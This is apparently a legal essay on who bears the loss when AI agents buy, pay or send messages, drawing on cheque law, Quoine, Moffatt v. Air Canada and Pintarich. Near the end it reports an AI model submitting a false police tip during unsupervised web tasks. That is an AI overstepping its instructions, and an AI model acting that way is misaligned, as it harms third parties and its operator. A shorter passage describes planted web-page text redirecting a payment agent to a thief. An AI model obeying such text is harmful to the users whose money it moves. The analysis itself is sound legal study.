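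Hoffman agrees with much of the theory but thinks Toomey's example is too easy. In real disputes, somebody has deployed the software and somebody has shipped the widgets, and UETA already applies. The hard cases arise when a person authorised the agent but not the transaction. Hoffman also fears that companies would deploy AI agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents did if "my agent did it, not me" became a defence.

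A less drastic way to protect users is to excuse them only from acts they could not have predicted. The 1999 memorandum to UETA's drafters proposed such a defence. But the seller sees the same order for $260 chairs whether the software overspent for a well-known reason or a new one. A better test is what the seller knew or should have noticed, as in the Model Law's optional article 8, because a seller can act on that before shipping.

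TinyFish mentions another proposal, which would apply tort law instead of contract law to highly uncertain bargaining by AI agents. A seller might then recover what it lost by relying on the order, such as the cost of delivering and collecting 50 chairs, but not the profit it expected from selling them. That would be a fair compromise when the buyer is a consumer, who has little control over the software, but less fair to a small furniture maker that had built the chairs to order for a large company.

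## Errors, hijacked agents and stolen signatures: who bears the loss

When an AI agent pays $260 for a chair, the firm still gets something it wanted. But the firm may not have wanted the transaction at all if a thief used its stored signature, an order for 50 became an order for 500 in transmission, or a stranger tricked the software into sending money. The thief has usually disappeared and the software has no assets, so the loss falls on someone who may have done nothing wrong.

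American law's most detailed rules on who bears the loss are for cheques, which people have forged for centuries and companies have signed by machine for decades.

### The stolen signature machine

Under section 3-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, an unauthorised signature generally has no effect as the signature of the person named. If a thief forges a company's signature on a cheque and the bank pays it, the bank has paid without the company's order and must normally put the money back, even if the forgery was perfect.

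In the Fifth Circuit case *Perini Corporation v. First National Bank of Habersham County* (1977), the construction company Perini had given up this protection. It wrote so many cheques that it used a machine to print R. A. Munroe's signature on them. In June 1969 it passed a resolution directing its banks to pay any cheque with a facsimile signature that resembled the specimen on file, "regardless of by whom or by what means" the signature had been put there.

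In September 1971 someone stole blank Perini cheques and either used the company's signature machine or copied its signature perfectly. A man calling himself Jesse Quisenberry deposited 17 of the cheques, worth about $1.1 million, at a bank in north Georgia. According to Perini, he wore high-heeled shoes and a false moustache, and the tape holding the moustache was once visible. He withdrew nearly all the money in cash and disappeared.

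The court held that the resolution barred Perini from recovering from its own banks over the forged signature. Perini had accepted that risk "voluntarily and at arms length" for the convenience of the machine. It also argued that the endorsements were flawed, because Quisenberry had signed only his own name on cheques made out to companies. The court rejected this argument because the flaw had not caused the loss. Perini's remaining claim was that the Georgia bank had taken the cheques in bad faith.

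The Fifth Circuit noted that a bank cannot enforce such an agreement if it lets the bank ignore reasonable commercial standards. In Arkwright v. NationsBank, another case about forged cheques, the Eleventh Circuit sent the dispute back to the trial court to decide whether the bank had used ordinary care.

Website terms that make the account holder responsible for every order from the account are a modern equivalent of the clause in Perini's resolution. A firm that gives an AI agent its login should look for such terms, because they could make the firm pay for a thief's orders as well as the agent's.

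A customer who has agreed to nothing can also lose protection under section 3-406 if its negligence contributes substantially to a forgery. Perini and the banks disputed whether Perini had left blank cheques in an unlocked cabinet, and whether different people held the three keys to the machine. In the 1970s a bank could pass the whole loss to a careless customer only if the bank itself had been careful. Under the current version, a court divides the loss if both were at fault. A firm that keeps the password to its signing software in a document open to all its staff would be in much the same position as one that left blank cheques in an unlocked cabinet.

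### Six forged cheques

Section 4-406 requires customers to examine their bank statements with reasonable promptness and report forgeries that they should have noticed. The New Mexico Statutes' *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration* (2018) contains the version used in most states, with the official comments. Customers have a reasonable time, of no more than 30 days, to examine a statement and report a forgery. If a customer does not report it, the bank can refuse to refund cheques by the same forger that it pays after that time.

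Suppose someone forges six $2,000 cheques, and the bank pays one on the 15th of each month from January to June. The bank sends the first statement on 31 January. The customer does not look at any statement until July, then reports all six cheques at once.

| Cheque | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January | Customer recovers $2,000 | The bank paid it before there was a statement to read |
| February | Customer recovers $2,000 | The bank paid it within 30 days of the first statement |
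| March to June | Customer loses $8,000 | A report by early March would have warned the bank |

This assumes that one person forged all the cheques, that the January statement was enough to reveal the first forgery, and that the bank acted in good faith and with ordinary care. It also assumes the bank cannot prove that the delay cost it money on the January or February cheque. If the bank could have frozen the forger's account in February, for example, the customer might lose those refunds too.

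The February cheque is the most doubtful, because 30 days is a maximum. A court might decide that a business with an accountant needed only two weeks, which would have ended on 14 February, the day before the bank paid. The New York Uniform Commercial Code's *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration* (2014) keeps an older version of the section, with a maximum of 14 days, so a New York customer would probably recover only the January cheque.

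If the bank was careless too, a court divides the loss on the later cheques, so a bank that was a quarter to blame would refund $2,000 of the $8,000. But a bank is not careless merely because no employee looked at the signatures, if automated processing is reasonable and common among similar banks. A year after the relevant statement, the customer loses the right to a refund even if the bank was careless. If the customer had signed a resolution like Perini's, it might recover nothing.

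The bank thus bears the loss from the early forgeries, which the customer had no chance to report, and the customer bears the loss from the repeats. Section 4-406 does not apply to orders placed by AI agents, but a judge could apply the same reasoning to a firm that received a monthly list of its software's purchases and never opened it.

How much a business can recover after a forgery can depend on who checks its bank statements. The notes to the New Mexico Statutes describe a business whose bookkeeper forged 211 cheques over 18 months. The bank gave the statements directly to the bookkeeper, and senior officers reviewed them only afterwards. The business could pursue claims for only about the last year of forgeries. A firm that has the same AI agent pay its bills and check its bank statements takes a similar risk, because a fault that causes a wrong payment may also keep the agent from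 detecting it.

### A slip at the checkout

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives people a limited right to undo errors such as typing 500 instead of 50. An individual who makes an error in dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, such as a shop's website, can avoid the effect of the error if the website gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The shopper must tell the shop promptly on discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

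A shop can avoid the problem by showing customers a page where they can check their orders. Small print will not help, because the parties may not vary this rule by contract.

Some lawyers apply the same rule to mistakes made by the shopper's own AI agent. Stern and Greenwood imagine an AI agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and suggest that the customer could reverse the purchase if the agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view and notes that providers use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size to reduce the risk.

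This stretches the section. The shopper asked for one mug and made no error; the error came from the shopper's own software, not the shop's. The shop's website may have displayed "100 mugs" on a review page before the AI agent clicked "buy". In that case, it would be strange to let the shopper cancel for lack of a chance to correct the order, since the shop had offered one and the shopper's software had not used it.

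The shopper could reply that the AI agent belongs to the company that provides it, so the shopper was dealing with another person's electronic agent. But the shop would then lose a sale because of a defect in a third company's product. The argument is stronger when the seller runs the AI agent. If a customer mistypes a quantity to a shop's own ordering chatbot, and the chatbot places the order without giving the customer a chance to check it, the case fits section 10 well.

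In an example from Proskauer, a user correctly asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, but the AI tool orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. A human assistant would have understood the request. Section 10 gives the user little help when the tool misinterprets an instruction in this way.

Under another part of the section, businesses can protect themselves by agreeing on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a firm could agree with its furniture supplier that the supplier will telephone a named manager about any order for more than 100 chairs. If the supplier ships 500 without calling, the firm has a good case for sending them back, provided it followed its own part of the procedure.

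Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies. Stern and Greenwood summarise the American rule from section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. A party can escape a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, materially harmed that party, and was not a risk that it bore. Either the other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable.

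In their example, an AI agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would ordinarily have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the booking included a note mentioning the conference in Texas.

### Ten bitcoins for one ether

A Singapore case shows how hard it is to apply the law of mistake when programs make the contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept trading going. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders, and few orders remained on the exchange.

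Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The only offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether when it had too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

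In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. They accepted that the two customers would never have expected to trade at such prices. But they considered this a mistaken assumption about how the exchange would work, not a mistake about a term of the trades, because both sides' programs had done exactly what they were programmed to do.

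The majority also considered whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at what Boonen, who had written the program, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. The answer to both was no. He had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in very unusual conditions, and had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it.

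The judges also counted knowledge gained after the programming was done. Someone who learns of another trader's mistake while the program is running, and leaves the program on to profit from it, has the relevant knowledge too. This prevents the most obvious abuse, but it does not help when the trades happen while everyone is asleep.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. That was easy to answer, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He thought the majority's approach required Boonen to have foreseen, when writing the program, that any trade at his price could only be a mistake. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to accept the results of every obvious malfunction.

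The majority answered that the traders had chosen to deal through programs without reserving a right to review the results. This is a fair point, because professional traders need to know quickly whether a trade is final. But Lord Mance would only have made such contracts voidable, so a court could refuse to cancel them if an innocent third party had since acquired the bitcoins. On these facts, the majority sacrificed a great deal for certainty.

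### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority's test depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. Boonen had chosen the figure of 10, so the judges could ask him why. The trial judge expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Kingsley Napley, an English law firm, thinks the case might have been much harder if the computer had set the price limits itself.

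Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI model to negotiate sales, and the model accepts an absurdly high offer from a buyer's AI agent. Nobody wrote a rule about that offer. The engineers who trained the model know it well but know nothing about the shop's chairs, so their knowledge is a poor substitute for the shop's.

It is better to examine the knowledge of the person who deployed the model. The majority in *Quoine* considered what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract was made. A court could likewise look at the shop's instructions to its model and at what its staff learned before the deal. If the owner had told the model to accept obvious pricing errors and ship before the buyer noticed, the owner should be treated like a programmer who had written that rule. But a typical owner will have told the model only to sell chairs at a good price, and a court following the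 majority would then find no relevant knowledge, even if the deal was absurd.

Lord Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it does not require anyone to have written a rule. A judge can ask what a reasonable furniture seller would have thought of the offer. This seems the better approach for AI agents, though it will catch only glaring mistakes.

### Five hundred chairs

Now suppose that the firm's AI agent, told to buy up to 50 chairs, orders 500 at $200 each. The bill is $100,000.

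If the manager had typed 500 herself on a website with no review page, she could try to use section 10. But she asked for 50 and her own software changed it to 500, so under that section she can probably rely only on the law of mistake. The firm can easily show that it assumed it was buying no more than 50 chairs and that a bill ten times its budget is a serious harm.

It will find the other two requirements harder to meet. The shop will say that a firm which lets software buy furniture without review accepts the risk of a wrong number, because anyone who has used such software knows that it makes mistakes. The firm can answer that it set a limit of 50 and never agreed to bear the loss if the software ignored that limit. A court could reasonably decide this either way.

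The shop must also have had reason to suspect a mistake, unless the contract would be unconscionable. A price 250 times the market rate would look wrong to anyone who knows the market, but an order for 500 ordinary chairs at the normal price would not, because schools and large offices buy that many. The shop would have more reason to suspect a mistake if the firm had never bought more than six chairs at a time, the delivery address was a small suite, or the order contained a note saying "one for each of our 50 staff". If no person at the shop saw any of this, an American judge would have to choose, as the judges in *Quoine* did, between judging the shop by what its programmers knew and judging it by what a sensible employee would have noticed.

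The firm would, however, have a stronger case on mistake than Quoine's customers had. The majority found no mistake about a term partly because the programs had worked as intended, and said that traders accepted the results at least within "their programmed parameters". An AI agent that orders 500 chairs when told to buy 50 has not worked as intended, and quantity is a term of the sale. The shop might still rely on apparent authority.

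Even if the firm loses, it may not owe the full $100,000. A shop that still has the chairs can normally sell them to someone else, so it would usually claim only its lost profit or any fall in the price. The firm should therefore cancel as soon as anyone notices the order, before the shop sends the chairs out.

### An agent misled by a web page

An AI agent that reads web pages may treat text planted there by a criminal as an instruction from its user. Suppose a consumer lets an AI agent use her bank account to pay for a hotel, and planted text on a travel site causes the agent to send $3,000 to a thief.

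In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, including debit card payments. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer *furnished* the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised.

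According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an "access device" can be a card, a code or any other means of access that a consumer can use to start a transfer. A saved password should therefore count. Under an official comment reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, the consumer is fully liable for transfers made by someone, such as a family member or co-worker, who exceeds the authority the consumer gave.

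Lawyers disagree about how clearly this applies to AI agents. Goodwin considers it largely settled that someone who hands credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible to the bank for what follows, unless the user had told the bank that the access had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, leaves open whether giving an AI agent access triggers the exception and what happens if someone compromises the agent.

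Goodwin's view is convincing when the software makes a bad purchase. If the AI agent buys 100 mugs, the consumer either bought them herself with a tool or gave access to a company whose software did more than she asked. Neither makes the payment unauthorised, and she has received the mugs.

That argument is less convincing when a thief has intervened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treats a payment as unauthorised if a hacker breaks into the consumer's phone, or into a company she had shared her account details with, and uses what he finds to pay himself. So she should be protected if a thief stole her password from the AI provider's servers, even though she had willingly given it to the provider.

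Planted text falls between these cases. The consumer can argue that the thief initiated the payment by taking over her software, as a hacker might take over the payment app on her phone. She gave the thief nothing, and if the AI agent is a tool, it is not a "person" to whom she could have furnished access.

The bank can reply that if the software is only her tool, she made the payment herself, and the definition covers only transfers that someone else initiates. It could also argue that the thief never obtained her password. He only influenced software that already had it, as a swindler might persuade a customer to send him money.

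The consumer's argument seems better, because she never decided to pay the thief, whereas the swindler's victim did choose to pay. Her case is closer to that of someone whose phone was hacked. But the Bureau wrote its answers on unauthorised transfers in 2021, and a court would have to extend them to cover this case.

If the payment was authorised, the consumer bears the whole $3,000. If it was unauthorised and she reports it within two business days of learning of a loss or theft, she loses at most $50. If she misses that deadline but reports within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, the U.S. Code caps her loss at $500. After that, there is no limit on her liability for later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

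The bank must prove that a transfer was authorised. It also cannot make the customer bear more of the loss for being careless. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, even writing a PIN on a debit card does not increase her liability, so letting software browse unfamiliar websites should not either. Perini could sign away its right to a refund for forged cheques, but a consumer cannot sign away her rights under Regulation E, so the bank's account terms cannot remove them. The terms may still be evidence that she gave someone actual authority.

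A separate rule limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit does not apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is unclear how this applies to AI agents. The main card networks go further than the law and promise that consumers will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, but a bank could still say that a purchase by an agent was authorised. The association also warns that AI agents may choose cheaper payment systems without this protection, including some based on cryptocurrency.

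No regulator appears to have resolved the matter. In January 2026 the association reported that federal and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents. In November, Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, still found no Bureau rule or guidance on such payments. A consumer who stops trusting an AI agent should therefore disconnect the software and also tell her bank, because notice to the bank ends the exception for access she furnished.

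Regulation E covers only how the loss is divided between the consumer and her bank. If the planted text caused the AI agent to order a laptop from an honest shop for delivery to the thief, the shop might still claim the price from her. She would argue that the order was the thief's act, not hers, and the shop would reply that she chose to give her card to software that strangers could mislead. A sensible compromise, based on cheque law, would be to protect her unless her own carelessness contributed substantially to the fraud, but no statute provides for this here.

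### If the account belongs to a firm

Regulation E covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not protect the firm that buys chairs. If planted text causes the firm's AI agent to send a wire transfer from its business account, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. Under that article, a bank can usually charge a business for a payment the business never authorised, if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure the business had agreed to. The business can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get access through someone it had trusted with its payments or from a source it controlled. An AI agent using the firm's login looks very much like a source the firm controls.

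These rules may change. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a joint committee with the American Law Institute on fraudulent cheques and wire transfers. It will study, "on a fast track", how Articles 3, 4 and 4A allocate the losses and whether they need amending. Kristen Adams, a law professor at Stetson, became its reporter in the summer. In Stetson Law's *Uniform Law Commission Role Is a Dream Come True for Prof. Adams*, she said the study could be complete in as little as six months and could recommend changes to the Code, new official comments or federal legislation.

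## Messages and statements sent in someone's name

Most of what an AI agent sends is correspondence, such as answers to customers, reminders about unpaid invoices and replies to complaints, rather than orders or payments. A message that contains no offer or acceptance cannot make a contract, but it can still cause trouble for the person whose name is on it.

Suppose the firm's AI agent handles its letters as well as its purchasing, and tells someone buying the firm's old chairs that they meet a fire-safety standard. This is a *representation*, a statement that another person may rely on. If it is false, the buyer may be able to claim compensation, usually by showing that the firm was careless or dishonest.

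An email from the agent to the landlord ending the firm's lease is a formal *notice*. It can change both sides' rights even if nobody relies on it, so the main question is whether someone with the power to give it did so. If the lease requires a signature, an automatic email footer may be enough.

If the agent tells the furniture shop in writing that the firm's own staff broke two of the new chairs, the message is an *admission*. It doesn't change anyone's rights, but the shop can use it as evidence.

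### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, under which passengers could not claim the discount after travelling.

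Moffatt bought two tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he found remarkable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), repeats a news report that attributes those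 words to the airline, but they are Rivers's reading of its argument.

Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and did not have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

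Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for the airline. The award was still much like one for a broken promise, since it reduced the price to the bereavement fare. Because liability depended on negligence, a company that had tested its chatbot carefully could in theory give a customer a wrong answer and owe nothing. Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would be enough, because Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot, and the decision doesn't establish that it used AI.

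In a message to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision a low-level one that analysed the problem rather superficially. That criticism is fair, but a higher court would probably have reached the same result, because few people would expect an airline to escape liability for a careless mistake on an ordinary web page. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the case as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

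Some businesses accept the cost of their AI software's mistakes rather than dispute it. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose software gave customers the wrong prices. Its chief executive honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

### The tax letter

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, discussed the debt with both men, and on 8 December the office sent Pintarich a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. Under the letter's terms, the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest.

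That was about $318,000 less than the full debt. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid by the deadline. In May 2016 the office decided to cancel only a small part of the interest.

Celantano had not meant to cancel it. He had typed some details into a computer template, which generated the letter, and he did not read the letter before it went out. He could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. He also thought, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

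In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges ruled for the tax office. They agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. The judges accepted that the result might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen very often.

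Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether sending the letter was within the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision. Celantano had the authority to decide, was doing his job and meant to send a letter. Kerr thought the office could not have disowned a letter that Celantano had dictated and then signed without noticing a typist's error, and he saw no difference when the error came from a template.

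Kerr added that a court's order is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended. The award to Moffatt in the Air Canada case, for example, was still Rivers's decision, even though it seems to have been $10 too low. The two fares listed in the case add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used a total of $1,630.36.

Kerr also doubted that these cases would stay rare, because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. His prediction looks better than the majority's now that software can write each letter from scratch, since an official can't check the wording of those letters by reading a single template.

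### Why the airline lost and the tax office won

Air Canada and the tax office each sent a misleading message through a machine to someone who relied on it, and both later acknowledged a mistake. But Air Canada is a business and can give a discount whenever it likes, while the tax office is a public body and can cancel interest only under a statute. In a case like Pintarich's, the statute requires the decision-maker to be satisfied of certain things, for example that special circumstances make it fair to cancel the interest, and a template cannot make that judgment.

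But the difference between the men's legal claims mattered more. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada's words were careless and that he had reasonably relied on them, and he could do so even if nobody at the airline had decided anything. Pintarich asked the court to review the 2016 decision, arguing that the office had already used its power in 2014 and could not use it again. His case therefore depended on the office having made a decision in 2014.

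Pintarich might have done better by basing his case on what the letter promised. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to rely on contract or estoppel. He did, but they refused to let him because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised those arguments at the trial. Kerr thought the arguments had some merit. Pintarich could still have lost, since Australian courts are reluctant to let estoppel stop an official from using a statutory power. But because the court did not rule on these arguments, the case does not show that a public body can always avoid being bound by letters its computer produces.

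Private law also has formal acts, and it tends to judge them by how they look to the recipient. In 1997 the House of Lords upheld a tenant's notice to end a lease even though the date was wrong by a day, because a reasonable landlord would have understood it. If a firm's AI agent sends its landlord a clear notice ending the lease, the firm is unlikely to avoid the notice's effect by proving that nobody there had decided to move. A stronger argument would be that the landlord knew the software handled only furniture.

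A legislature can settle the matter by providing that a computer program's decision counts as the agency's, as in an Australian statute on business names that Kerr cited. Without such a provision, the majority's test could also hurt the government. If a department lets an AI agent reject applications and no official reaches a conclusion about them, an applicant could argue that the department has not refused the application.

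The judges also disagreed about policy. The majority's test protects the public from paying for a concession that no official chose to make, while Kerr's protects people who act on official letters. He pointed out that Pintarich's bank had also relied on the letter. Kerr's view seems better for automated letters, because the tax office can check its own templates and a bank cannot.

### An apology as evidence

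American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. But under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party may use its opponent's statements, including those the opponent's employees make about matters within their jobs. Moffatt could have used the employee's email about "misleading words" this way in an American court. An ordinary admission is not conclusive, so the opponent can still explain or contradict it.

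An AI agent's email fits the rule awkwardly, because the rule defines a statement as something a *person* asserts. A court could regard the software as a tool and treat the email as the firm's own statement, or it could regard the email as machine output and hold that the hearsay rule does not apply. The shop may be able to use the email as evidence either way, so the parties would mostly argue about how much it proves.

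An admission written by an AI agent may prove very little. An employee who writes "we broke two of the chairs" has probably seen the damage or heard about it, and has good reason not to say so if it is untrue. An AI agent may write the same words only because an apology is a common reply to a complaint. If the software had no information about the delivery, its email is poor evidence of who broke the chairs. The email becomes much stronger evidence if the manager reads it and tells the shop it is correct, because she has then adopted the statement as her own.

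### California's ban on blaming the AI

California bars the argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule took effect on 1 January 2026.

The committee's analysis cited the Air Canada case but found no defendant who had won with this defence. The bill's supporters wanted to rule the argument out before companies spent years testing it in court. The California Chamber of Commerce and Technet, a technology trade group, worried that judges would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*, records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences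 and evidence.

As enacted, the rule lets defendants offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether somebody else was at fault. A company may not argue that "the AI did it by itself", but it may argue that no sensible company could have foreseen what the AI did. The two arguments are similar, but the second is more useful to a court because it leads to evidence about what the company tested and what warnings it had. Companies that build or use AI agents can still blame each other, so Baker McKenzie advises them to document who is responsible for what.

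A claimant who relies on the rule must still prove every part of the claim, so a similar rule in Australia would not have helped Pintarich, who lost because he could not prove that there had been a decision. It is also doubtful whether the rule covers a seller who sues the firm for the price of 50 chairs, because the seller's complaint would be that the firm has not paid, rather than that an AI caused harm.

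### A tip that nobody asked for

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One of the pages was on a site where the police collect tips about open cases. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the page's form, ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports.

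The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the impact of the cases it found as minimal.

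Nobody had told the model to contact the police. But Anthropic had told it to carry out tasks on web pages that nobody had chosen in advance, and many web pages have forms. A human assistant given the same instruction would probably have realised that the instruction did not cover a murder inquiry. So if the model were a legal agent, it would have had no actual authority to send the tip. If it is a tool, Anthropic was using it, and the tip was closer to an accident with Anthropic's equipment than to a statement by Anthropic.

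That distinction matters most in criminal law. In Pennsylvania it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. The offence requires someone to have that knowledge, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

A civil claim would not require that knowledge. If detectives had spent a week on the tip, the city might have sued for the cost. Under California's rule, Anthropic could not have argued in its defense that the model acted autonomously. The city would still have had to prove carelessness and a loss the law compensates, but it could have argued that an unwanted form was a foreseeable result of the task. Nobody relied on the tip, however, so the city would have had little to claim.

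### Letters of condolence

In late 2004 the American press reported that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had used a machine to sign letters of condolence to the families of soldiers killed in Iraq and Afghanistan. A soldier whose brother had died in Iraq told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that this was an insult. Rumsfeld replied that he had written and approved more than 1,000 letters, that the machine had helped them reach families quickly, and that he would now sign each one himself.

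The letters were lawful, since he had approved the use of his signature. The families resented them because they implied personal attention that the sender had not given. The lawyers' mass letters to debtors did the same, but the families, unlike the debtors, had no statute to rely on. Signing a letter by hand takes only a few seconds, but it shows that the secretary at least had that family's letter in front of him.

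Someone who sends a letter written by AI may give it even less attention, because they may not have chosen the words either. Little law covers such letters between friends. California's 2019 law on bots, for example, was aimed at people who use them deceptively to sell things or influence votes. Whether to disclose that an AI wrote a personal message is therefore mostly a question of manners.

Disclosing the use of software works well when the recipient mainly wants the information. Few people mind learning that software arranged a meeting, but many object when it writes condolences. In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about a mass shooting at another university and disclosed at the bottom that it had used ChatGPT. Many students were offended to learn that nobody had taken the trouble to write the message, and the office apologised.

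If a recipient would think less of a message on learning that an AI wrote it, the sender should write it personally, even if the result is short and clumsy. Hiding the AI's part is worse than disclosing it, because the recipient may find out later, as Rumsfeld's correspondents found out that a machine had signed his letters. Using software to check spelling, or to suggest a draft that the sender rewrites, seems harmless, since the sender has still thought about the recipient and meant what the message says.

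Rumsfeld at least knew the letters were going out. Someone who lets an AI agent answer all their email could send condolences to a friend before learning that anyone has died. The agent should leave such messages for its user to answer.

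## How to write the authority and keep proof of it

Many of the disputes that the firm's one-line instruction to buy chairs could cause are about what it leaves out, such as whether the agent may agree to a maintenance contract and what the seller knows about the limits on the agent's authority. The firm can settle most of these questions before the agent starts work, but it also needs a record of that authority that would convince a judge.

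### What the agent may do

An instruction to "buy chairs" could include opening a customer account, taking out finance or consenting to marketing emails. A list of permitted acts is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee every extra that a website will offer, but the agent will have to stop and ask more often. Goodwin advises payment providers and sellers to define the type of transaction, the amounts, the permitted sellers or categories, the timing, and how much discretion the agent has over conditions the user did not specify. People easily forget this last point, but it would settle a dispute over whether the agent was allowed to choose orange chairs.

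Price and quantity limits work best together. An agent limited only to a $10,000 total could buy ten chairs at $1,000 each, and one limited only to $200 per chair could buy 500 chairs. The firm should also say whether the limits apply to each order or to all orders combined, since software that loses track of its first order might order another 50.

Separate approval suits acts that are expensive, unusual or hard to undo. It can help the seller as well as the firm, because a user who could have corrected an order and chose not to has arguably adopted it, as Stern and Greenwood point out. But a manager who receives thirty requests a day will soon stop reading them. If the orders are similar, she can approve a list that identifies each one, as Rankin advised for the marshals' commissions. Many consumers seem to want to approve payments themselves. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets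 Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

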